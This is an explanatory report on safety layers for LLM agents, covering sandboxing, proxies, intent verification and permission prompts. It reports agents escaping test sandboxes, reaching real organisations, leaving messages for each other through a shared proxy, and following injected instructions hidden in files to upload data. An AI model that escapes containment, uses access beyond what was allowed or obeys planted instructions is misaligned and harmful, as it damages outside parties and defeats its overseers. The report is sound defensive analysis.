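# Safety layers around LLM agents: sandboxing, intent checks, consequence simulation, monitoring and rollback

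## What an agent does and where a safety layer acts

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop, with tools to read files, change databases, run programs and write to people. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. A safety layer is the part of this software that limits, checks, records or reverses the agent's actions. It sits outside the model, so it can keep working when the model makes a mistake.

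### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old drafts from a project folder and email the finished report to a client, Dana. The software sends the model this instruction along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. One tool lists files, another deletes them, and a third sends email.

The model can't do any of these things itself. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. Here the first call requests the contents of the project folder, and the software returns, say, eleven file names. The model then requests the deletion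 of seven drafts, and the software deletes them and adds a confirmation. The next call contains Dana's address, a subject line and the attachment, and the mail tool sends the message. Finally, the model writes a closing line to the user without a tool call, which the software treats as the signal to stop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and notes that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls. It also points out that the agent's main output is often what has changed on the machine rather than the closing message. In the office example, the user reads one line of text, but seven files are gone and Dana has received an email. Changes like these, whether to files, databases, accounts, machines or what people know, are the agent's effects.

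The application's own software usually runs an agent's tools, so the operator can check a call before it runs. The model's provider runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. According to Anthropic's guide, the application then normally sees the call only after it has finished, so the operator can't check it first.

### Where outside software can intervene

The most obvious place for a safety layer to act is before the call runs. A check that can stop an action at this point is called a gate. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime for agents on a user's own machine that keeps the model's proposal separate from its execution. The runtime rejects malformed calls, checks the rest against its rules, and then allows each call, denies it, or asks a person to confirm it. It records the decision and runs only the calls that pass. After a denial, the model receives a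 message and can try something else, so the task can continue. For the office task, the rules might let the agent list files freely, require confirmation for deletions, and block mail to unknown addresses.

The software that gates an agent's actions can itself fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a script (a "hook") that runs before a tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the script crashes, times out or never starts because its path was mistyped, the call will usually go ahead unless the user has set the hook to block on failure. The user may see an error notice. Jin and colleagues chose the opposite default, which is to refuse when a tool is unknown or permissions are unclear. The permissive default keeps a broken script from halting a day's work, but it seems wrong for a hook meant to enforce a security policy.

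Once a call is running, the gate has already allowed it, and the remaining protection is the environment. If the operating system confines the delete tool to the project folder, a wrong path outside that folder produces an error message and the files there survive. But a sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, the restricted environment for its commands, applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools that come from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

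Some actions give a safety layer another chance to step in, after the call runs but before its effect gets out. A mail tool can place the message to Dana in an outbox and report back that it is waiting there. Nothing has reached Dana yet, and the message can be cancelled without any effect on her until a person or program commits it, that is, makes its effect permanent or visible outside. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper about changing an agent's instructions midway through a task, recommends restructuring actions in this way to delay the steps that can't be undone.

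After a tool call, software can still log what happened, look for signs of trouble and try to reverse any damage. Claude Code also runs hooks at this stage, and Anthropic suggests using them to write file changes to an audit trail. Such a hook can pass a warning to the model, but only after the tool has already run. Software can also inspect the call's result before the model reads it, because a returned web page or document may contain hostile instructions. *SafeHarness* (2026), a proposed security architecture for agents, filters tool outputs at this point, as do the proxies described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. This filtering may prevent the next call that the hostile text was meant to cause.

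### The agent's state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues divide the situation at any moment *t* into a pair, (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E*, the "epistemic" state, consists of the agent's context (the text that the model receives at each step) and the information the agent has gathered. *W* is the state of the world that the agent's actions have changed. NIST draws a similar boundary with the term "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system.

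Context is text held by the surrounding software, which can cut it off at any earlier point. Suppose the user notices, a minute after the email left, that the report contains last year's figures. Deleting the last few entries restores the context to exactly what it was before the mail tool ran, but Dana's copy stays on another company's mail server. A better model wouldn't help because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, no planner can unsend an email that has already arrived.

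Cutting the context can even make matters worse. The agent now has no record of having sent anything, so if the user tells it to carry on, it may well send Dana a second copy. Any sensible rollback has to pair the shortened context with an accurate account of the state of the outside world. Zhai and colleagues propose a procedure that does this by planning the rest of the task from the earlier context and the current state of the world, after whatever repairs were possible.

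Claude Code's rewind menu has the same split, letting a user restore the conversation, the files, or both. According to Anthropic, restoring files undoes edits the agent made with its file-editing tools but not changes it made by running shell commands. A file the agent deleted through the shell stays deleted after a restore, even though it was on the user's own disk.

An agent's own state is harder to restore when the agent has persistent memory. Many agents keep notes or instruction files that load at the start of each session, and Anthropic warns that any text injected into them reloads each time too. Shortening a conversation doesn't change these files, so someone has to identify the bad entry and remove it.

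### Restorable, compensable and irreversible effects

How much of *W* can come back depends on the effect, and three words recur from here on.

An effect is restorable if a further action can return the affected state exactly to what it was. Renaming a folder is restorable, for example, because renaming it back leaves no trace that matters. Zhai and colleagues write this as the condition that an action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing.

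An effect is compensable if it cannot be exactly reversed but a later action can leave things in an acceptable state. For example, someone who books the wrong train can cancel the ticket and pay a fee. The fee is lost, but most travellers would find the result acceptable.

An effect is irreversible if neither remedy is available with the means at hand, or only at a prohibitive cost. Erasing the only copy of a photograph is irreversible. (Zhai and colleagues use a finer scale, which belongs with the account of rollback.)

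An action's class depends on its circumstances, which makes these classes harder to apply than they look. The command that deletes the seven drafts is restorable if last night's backup contains them and irreversible if there is no backup. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. That seems right for the wrong figures in Dana's report. If the attachment had been a list of colleagues' salaries, a correction would achieve very little, since Dana would already have read it. A single label for the whole mail tool will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the mistakes that matter are the ones that treat an irreversible effect as compensable.

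### Where the risk comes from

Anthropic classifies the risks of agents by their source. One source is the user, who may be malicious or careless. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to the file system. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

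The model may also do something that nobody asked for. *AgentWall* (2026), a paper on a safety layer for agents on personal machines, describes a developer asking an agent to tidy a project directory. The agent correctly finds the stale files, but also removes configuration files that the developer meant to keep. The Australian guidance describes an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots.

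Outside attackers typically use prompt injection, in which they place text where the agent will read it and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. For example, a phishing email can get a mail-reading agent to download malware. Attackers can also use conventional attacks against the surrounding software.

NIST groups the risks a little differently. Its notice covers hostile inputs, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still pursue the wrong objective. It excludes the deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks.

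All three of Anthropic's sources can produce an identical tool call. An agent might try to delete everything in the project folder because the user named the wrong folder, because the model mistook the final report for a draft, or because one of the files contained a hidden instruction. Software that checks only the call cannot tell these cases apart. Limits on access are attractive largely because they don't require identifying the source. In Anthropic's example, credentials that never enter the agent's environment cannot be stolen from it, whichever source is at fault. The usefulness of intent checks depends more on the source. Comparing an action with the user's request can catch a model that has strayed from it, but is little use when the user actually asked for the harmful action.

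### Likelihood and blast radius

The same Anthropic account splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second factor is usually called the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Training reduces the likelihood of failure because a well-trained model misreads fewer instructions and follows fewer injected ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this does and doesn't buy. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one tool call out of 10,000, independently each time. Over 10,000 calls, the chance of at least one such mistake is

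1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Training that makes the mistake ten times rarer brings this down to about 10%, a large gain. But if the agent's credentials allow it to erase the live customer database, losing that database is still the worst case. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an attacker can keep rewording an injection until one works.

A model's behaviour is probabilistic. Anthropic says that training and instructions shape what an agent "tends to do" but don't limit what it can do. Permissions set that limit, so the Australian guidance treats an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it can introduce.

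One could reply that if the likelihood gets low enough, the blast radius becomes academic. I don't think the reply works.

As agents become more reliable, people give them wider access, which increases the damage a failure can do. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Greater capability also adds to the potential damage, because better models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic cites too large a blast radius as its reason for not shipping Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

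Training still matters a great deal, because some agents need broad access to do their job. Anthropic concedes that where no boundary in the environment is available, defences in the model have to compensate.

### Five components and their questions

Outside the model, five components do most of the work.

- Sandboxed execution runs the agent's code inside a boundary that, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, limits what the agent can read, write and modify; it answers the question "What can the agent reach?"
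- Intent verification compares a proposed action with the user's request and the authority behind it, and asks "Did the user ask for this, and may they?"
- Consequence simulation predicts an action's result or, as in one method from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), runs the action in a separate copy before the live environment changes, to answer "What would happen?"
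- Anomaly monitoring watches the record of the agent's actions for broken rules or unusual behaviour, and asks "Is something going wrong?"
- Rollback, together with the holding back of outside effects, returns changed state to a saved copy or delays an effect until a later decision releases it, and answers "Can we still take this back?"

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a check on individual tool calls, notes that a sandbox limits where an action runs but does not determine whether the action is acceptable. In the office task, a sandbox around the project folder protects every other folder on the machine. The finished report is in the project folder with the seven drafts, so the sandbox will let the agent delete the report as well as the drafts.

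## Sandboxed execution: limiting what an agent can reach

A coding agent on a laptop normally has all of its user's permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* identifies this risk in command-line agents. In the office task, the agent that deletes the drafts could also open the user's saved passwords and tax returns. A sandbox removes most of that access. Its reliability depends on which part of the computer enforces the boundary and how much the sandboxed code still shares with the host machine.

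### What each boundary shares with the host

Nearly everything a program does outside its own memory goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, the program makes a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Linux has more than three hundred of these calls. Sandboxes differ in which calls they allow and which kernel handles them.

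The lightest sandboxes restrict an ordinary process. On Linux, seccomp attaches a filter that checks the number of each system call and its numeric arguments. The filter can block whole kinds of operation, such as loading new code into the kernel, but it can't read file names, so it can't allow access to a draft report while blocking access to a password file. Landlock can restrict access to particular files. A process gives up access to everything except certain directories, and neither it nor any program it starts can get that access back. Bubblewrap, a small tool, builds a private view of the file system from chosen directories, so the code inside can't see any other files. It can also block network access. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt uses the kernel to enforce a written profile of permitted operations.

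These restrictions slow the sandboxed code very little, but it still runs on the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker needs either a gap in the rules, such as a writable file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, or a kernel bug that a permitted system call can trigger. Some kernel bugs remove the boundary completely, because the kernel enforces it.

A container gives a program its own file system, process list and network interfaces, and limits its memory and processor time, but the host's kernel still handles every system call. An attacker can also target the runtime, which is the software that starts containers, or orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of them. Operators sometimes switch off most of a container's protections for convenience, or give it access to the control channel of Docker, the most common container tool. The agent may then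 be able to escape without exploiting a software bug.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers an ordinary container generally not a strong security boundary by itself. It advises running the container inside a virtual machine as the bare minimum, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

gVisor sits between a container and a virtual machine. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, making only a narrow set of calls to the host. An attacker has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host kernel that this narrow set can reach. The price is speed in programs that make many system calls, and some programs that depend on unusual kernel features won't run.

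A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. Taking over the guest's kernel doesn't by itself give an attacker access to anything outside the virtual machine. The guest and host still share the physical hardware, the hypervisor and virtual devices such as the disk and network card, which are host software that processes data from the guest. To escape, an attacker has to break one of these or use a folder or connection that someone opened on purpose.

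Some virtual machines, such as Firecracker, have very few devices, which leaves less to attack. Kata Containers runs each container in its own small virtual machine. Bontha, an advocate quoted in Superuser, recommends it for agents partly because destroying the machine leaves nothing in memory for the next agent to pick up.

### Files, network and credentials

A fully isolated agent couldn't do the office task, because it needs the project folder and a way to send mail. Every useful sandbox therefore allows some access, and much of the design work goes into keeping that access narrow.

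Files enter the sandbox through a mount, which makes a host directory visible inside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers mounts that are read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. An approved folder can contain a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location, and that location may be outside the folder. Anthropic therefore advises following the link first and checking where it leads, rather than checking the link's name.

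Egress control limits what the sandbox can reach over the network. Typically, the sandbox has no direct connection, and all traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist of approved domains. The protection depends heavily on how the sandbox forces traffic through the proxy. Some setups only set an environment variable containing the proxy's address, which a program can ignore.

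In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for comparing sandboxes. A score of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means rules that the process can ignore, such as the proxy variable. Software that the process can't bypass but an operator could reconfigure scores 2. Kernel rules that nobody can lift once they apply, such as those of Landlock and seccomp, score 3, and structural barriers score 4. The taxonomy, which dates from March 2026, scores files, network, credentials and four other layers separately, so a sandbox can score high for computation and low for the network.

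Operators usually keep credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems) on the host, outside the sandbox, and have a proxy add them to approved outgoing requests. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a separate single-session token with reduced rights. This token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

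This arrangement prevents an attacker from stealing the key and using it later from another computer. It doesn't prevent all misuse, because the agent can still make any request that the proxy will approve and sign while the session lasts.

A sandbox can also reveal more than its builders expect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked an agent to find out what it could from inside a sandbox with no access to the outside network. The agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings and identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. One request to an internal service returned over a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to build an accurate timeline of the institute's research. AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. The agent did not escape,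 but this kind of information would help with an escape.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 account is useful because it covers three products with quite different boundaries and includes the failures. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, praised it for that reason. He complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, so users cannot judge how far to trust them.

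Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The agent can't reach the user's computer, and the container protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers separate. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's own files. OpenAI made a similar choice for Codex in ChatGPT, where the first practical safeguard is to give the agent an isolated container as its own computer, according to a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer.

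Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where it needs access to the shell and the real project. At launch it could read freely, but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved nearly every request and soon gave the prompts little attention. Anthropic then added a local sandbox, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox is built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux, and it lets the agent read files and write inside the workspace but blocks network access by default.

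That number counts interruptions, not attacks stopped. The indirect argument for a safety gain is that a developer who sees one prompt instead of six is more likely to read it. A weakness of the design is that a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run unrestricted.

Cowork's users often can't read shell commands, so asking them to approve exceptions would be close to meaningless. Anthropic first put the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with only the chosen workspace and a settings folder mounted from the host. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop back to the host and kept only code execution inside.

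It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach. That seems fair for the code, but the security of the loop now depends on its own software being sound. The same is true of the local tool servers that Anthropic moved out at the same time, partly because some of them have to work with programs on the host. The isolation also makes monitoring harder, because a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine.

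### Two failures at the edge of the sandbox

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code, including three in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings file contains a hook that an attacker wrote. Claude Code read project settings during startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

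The sandbox technology made no difference here, because the software acted on untrusted input before the sandbox boundary existed. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software ignore project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. It now recommends treating the opening of a project like a request from the internet.

The second failure happened with the sandbox fully in place. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's service, because the product can't work without calling the model. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

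The rule worked as written, and the trouble was in what such a rule means. An ordinary proxy decides on the name of the destination. The rest of an encrypted connection is opaque to it, including which function of the service the request uses and whose account it concerns. Approving a destination therefore approves everything one can do there. If *D* is the set of approved destinations and *F*(*d*, *k*) is the set of functions available at destination *d* to someone with key *k*, then the sandbox has granted

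⋃ *F*(*d*, *k*), over every *d* in *D* and every key *k* that the agent can obtain.

The operator usually has one element of this set in mind, such as "send text to the model with our key". The attacker in this case used a different function (file upload) and a different key. Operators can easily overlook the keys, because an attacker can bring one into the sandbox even if the operator keeps all of its own credentials out.

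Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of capability. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic similarly explains in its documentation for a separate agent-hosting service that permission to connect applies to the whole destination, whatever the company expects the agent to do there. A code-hosting site that an agent needs for downloads generally accepts uploads as well. Some services also fetch web addresses for a client, so approving such a service in effect approves the addresses it can fetch.

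The fix was a proxy that inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch something else. This kind of rule is much narrower than a list of domains, but it takes more work because someone has to write it for each service and keep it correct as the service changes.

Anthropic draws a broader lesson about components built in-house. The hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp all held up, but the proxy it had built around them failed. Anthropic had also fallen back on egress control after an internal exercise in which a tricked employee pasted in a malicious prompt, so it was relying heavily on the least tested part of the system.

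### Can agents get out?

Researchers can measure whether standard sandboxes continue to contain capable models. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, puts six papers in its category of escape and adversarial benchmarks. Of these, the paper by Marchand and colleagues at Oxford and AISI addresses containers most directly.

SandboxEscapeBench puts a model in a container that has a known weakness and asks it to get out. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still inside a second sandbox. The model succeeds only if it submits the exact flag, a secret string stored in a file on the virtual machine. Of the 18 tasks, eight concern the container runtime and its configuration, six the kernel, and four the orchestration software. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would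 need, and two others checked the ratings.

The model has a shell and, in most tasks, full administrator rights within the container. It is told to escape but not where the weakness is. In the original runs, each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text read or written) per attempt.

The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about half of their attempts. They did well on difficulties 1 and 2, which are mostly configuration mistakes developers make when setting up tools in a hurry. Both succeeded 40% of the time at difficulty 3, and no model solved anything at difficulty 4 or 5. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

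The lower scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below its predecessor, and the paper suggests that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But the model also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and language resembling a refusal appeared partway through nearly half of its attempts. The low score may therefore partly reflect unwillingness. A different prompt might remove that reluctance, so the score may not show that the container is safe.

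The top scores in the table were out of date within two months, when Marchand and colleagues added newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the attempted exploit had crashed it. With five attempts at each of 18 tasks, that would be 76 successes out of 90. The budget was forty times larger than in the first runs, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. Even so, a benchmark with no unsolved tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of what models can do.

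The benchmark measures what happens when a container has a vulnerability, not how often real containers have one, and nobody was monitoring the models or trying to stop them. The results imply that an agent will probably find a known vulnerability left unfixed. Configuration mistakes and unpatched software can both be fixed, and the paper recommends that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

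Virtual machines were outside the benchmark's scope. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports a security firm's informal test of GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the firm had preview access. By the firm's count, the model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times, although the first escape crashed the host before it was complete. The last escape used previously unknown flaws. The host was one developer's computer running an older version of Linux, and the tester had turned off some processor protections. The model did not get out of Firecracker, but it did crash the machine.

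Trail of Bits concludes from its test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an AI agent. It recommends minimal virtual machines, fast updates, few privileges, active monitoring, limits on running time and a fresh environment for every use. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reported the result with the verdict "It won't work", which is too sweeping because one kind of virtual machine contained the agent in the test.

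### Do agents leave when nobody asks them to?

The models in those tests were instructed to escape, and AISI specifies that models reliably get past common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so". An office agent has no such instruction. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examines how models behave when they haven't been told to escape. Its evaluation gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task.

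Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, ranging from light separation to full virtual machines. Each has a flaw that is easy to find, so that the result depends on what the model chooses to do. The lure outside may be a credential, a file or an imitation internet service. Some tasks cannot be completed from inside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or thoroughness but never give permission to leave.

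Recent Claude models accessed, tried to access or looked at something outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, according to the Anthropic announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). They much less often used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* puts that rate at 0.6 to 1.6% for the recent models, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

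The improvement is large, but Anthropic says it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of models suspecting a test. The recent models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older ones. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. The rates also don't estimate behavior in ordinary use, because every scenario contains a flaw and a temptation.

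When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) described the sandbox and set out six rules, the models reached outside it 68 to 96% less often. Recent models then did so in about 2% of cases or less, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. In some cases the models had presumably misunderstood what the boundary was, which is reason enough to describe it to them. The description and rules are still only instructions, though, and Mythos 5's failure rate with them was high.

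### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm that summarised OpenAI's statement, notes that the evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could carry out complex attacks, so attacking systems was part of their assigned task.

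The general cause was the one opening that OpenAI had left, a proxy for downloading software packages. According to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, this proxy was the agents' only permitted route to the network, and it had flaws. Agents in separate sandboxes also used it to leave messages for each other. An OpenAI team noticed one of these messages in late May but did not act on it, and the first response in July left a known flaw in the rebuilt machine unpatched.

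A proxy on the boundary is part of the boundary, so it needs the same patching and scrutiny as the hypervisor. Giving each agent a separate copy of the proxy would have removed the message board. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after another agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Network rules therefore need to cover address lookups as well as web traffic.

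Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, left the test machines online, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. In one case, software that Claude published as part of the exercise ran on 15 real systems.

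The six runs were about one in 23,500. None of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The review missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

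Anthropic recommends testing every path to the internet before an evaluation starts and watching the logs while it runs. A sandbox around a capable attacker has to protect everyone outside it, even if it holds nothing of value. Anthropic admits that it misjudged what needed protecting because the test environments held only fictional companies and so looked low-risk.

The models reacted differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 concluded again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. As Anthropic says, three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show why the sandbox boundary can't depend on the model knowing whether it is in a simulation, especially when its instructions have misinformed it.

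### Is sandboxing sufficient?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, worries about more than agents escaping their sandboxes. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that the OpenAI agents in separately isolated sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He connects this to prompt injection. A worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, needs a payload that takes over its host and a host that passes the payload on, and text can be the payload when the host is an agent.

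Ordinary office agents already share email, chat channels and documents. Green argues that sandboxing each agent separately wouldn't stop self-copying prompt injections from spreading, because they travel through channels that the sandboxes have to leave open. He cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will propagate such injections, but adds that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

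Others reply that the sandboxes in these incidents were poorly set up. The Coder executive in TechRadar calls the escape a red herring and says the OpenAI incident would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Jake Moore of the security company ESET said in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's case showed "a clear design fault", since models reach the outside world only if people give them the access or the tools. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

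The reply is right about Anthropic's incidents, where the path was open and no agent had to break anything. It fits OpenAI's case less well. A late patch and an ignored warning are failures of operation, but the agents first got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Careful configuration can't fix unknown flaws, but it can limit what an agent can reach by exploiting them.

The reply also depends heavily on what "properly configured" means. The same executive says that until recently there was no precise way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one, so it is hard to see why he is confident that a good one would have worked. If an escape is taken as proof that the sandbox was badly configured, his claim can never turn out false. Scoring each layer beforehand, as the taxonomy he describes tries to do, would at least make the claim testable.

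Configuration can partly address Green's point about communication. For example, OpenAI could give each test agent a private package store. An equivalent is hard to see for an assistant whose job is to read its user's mail, because it has to process messages from strangers. A sandbox can limit what a hijacked assistant can do next. That may well be enough to stop a worm if the assistant can't send messages unattended, but most people who want such an assistant want it to send messages.

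### What a perfect sandbox still permits

Even if the isolation had no bugs and the configuration matched the operator's intentions exactly, an agent could still do harm with the access it was meant to have. An incident in AISI's own testing comes close to this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and that the testers had connected it deliberately, unlike in the cases with Irregular.

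Less dramatic harm follows the same pattern, such as when an agent deletes the finished report that sits among the drafts. A mount that forbids deletion helps, but an agent with write permission can presumably still replace a good report with a bad one. A snapshot might restore the file, but it wouldn't help with an email the agent sent through a mail service that the user connected for that purpose.

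Let *G* be the set of effects that a sandbox allows and *T* the smaller set that a particular task requires. A perfect sandbox guarantees that nothing outside *G* happens, so the blast radius is the worst effect in *G*. Operators can reduce it by bringing *G* closer to *T*, which works well up to a point. For example, the operator of the office agent can restrict mail to the addresses of existing clients and limit attachments to files from the project folder.

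Dana is an existing client, and the project folder may well hold a spreadsheet of what the firm charges her competitors. To keep the spreadsheet from reaching her, the rule would have to name the finished report, and the operator would have to write a new rule for every email. The information needed to write each rule is in the user's request, which the sandbox never reads.

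## Intent verification: checking an action against what the user asked

Intent verification checks an agent's action against what the user asked for, which is information a sandbox does not use. A person, a second model or an ordinary program can do the checking. This is harder than it sounds because "intent" covers three questions that can have different answers.

### Relevance, authorisation and origin

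Suppose a user tells an office agent, "Clear out my old invoices." For each action the agent proposes, a check might test whether the action serves the request (relevance), whether the user has permitted it and has the right to do so (authorisation), and whether the instruction behind it came from the user (origin).

The agent finds invoices from 2017 in the user's own folder and in an archive that belongs to the accounts department. Deleting the archived copies is relevant, since they are old invoices, but it isn't authorised. The user has no right to empty the archive, and the company may have a legal duty to keep it. Conversely, if the user gave the agent standing permission last month to empty the spam folder, emptying it now is authorised but has nothing to do with invoices.

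Now suppose one invoice contains a line of white text telling the reader to send copies of every invoice to an outside address before deleting anything. Backing up files before deleting them sounds sensible, and the user often emails invoices. A reviewer who didn't know that the instruction came from the invoice could easily approve sending the copies.

Instructions from outside are sometimes legitimate, though. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. The user has left the choice of tasks to the list, so the agent has to read it with a tool and follow it. A check that refused every instruction in a document would block this request.

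### Human approval

A user who approves each action could in principle settle all three questions, since nobody knows better what they wanted. But an approval prompt typically shows little more than a command. A prompt to approve emailing the invoices might show the recipient's address but not the white text that suggested it.

People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To measure attention, someone has to slip in a command that users should refuse.

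Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

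The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, which probably lowered their catch rate. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Even so, one in seven is a very low catch rate, and low stakes alone wouldn't explain why it fell as the session went on.

The study also suggests that a tired person catches little that an automatic reviewer misses. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those.

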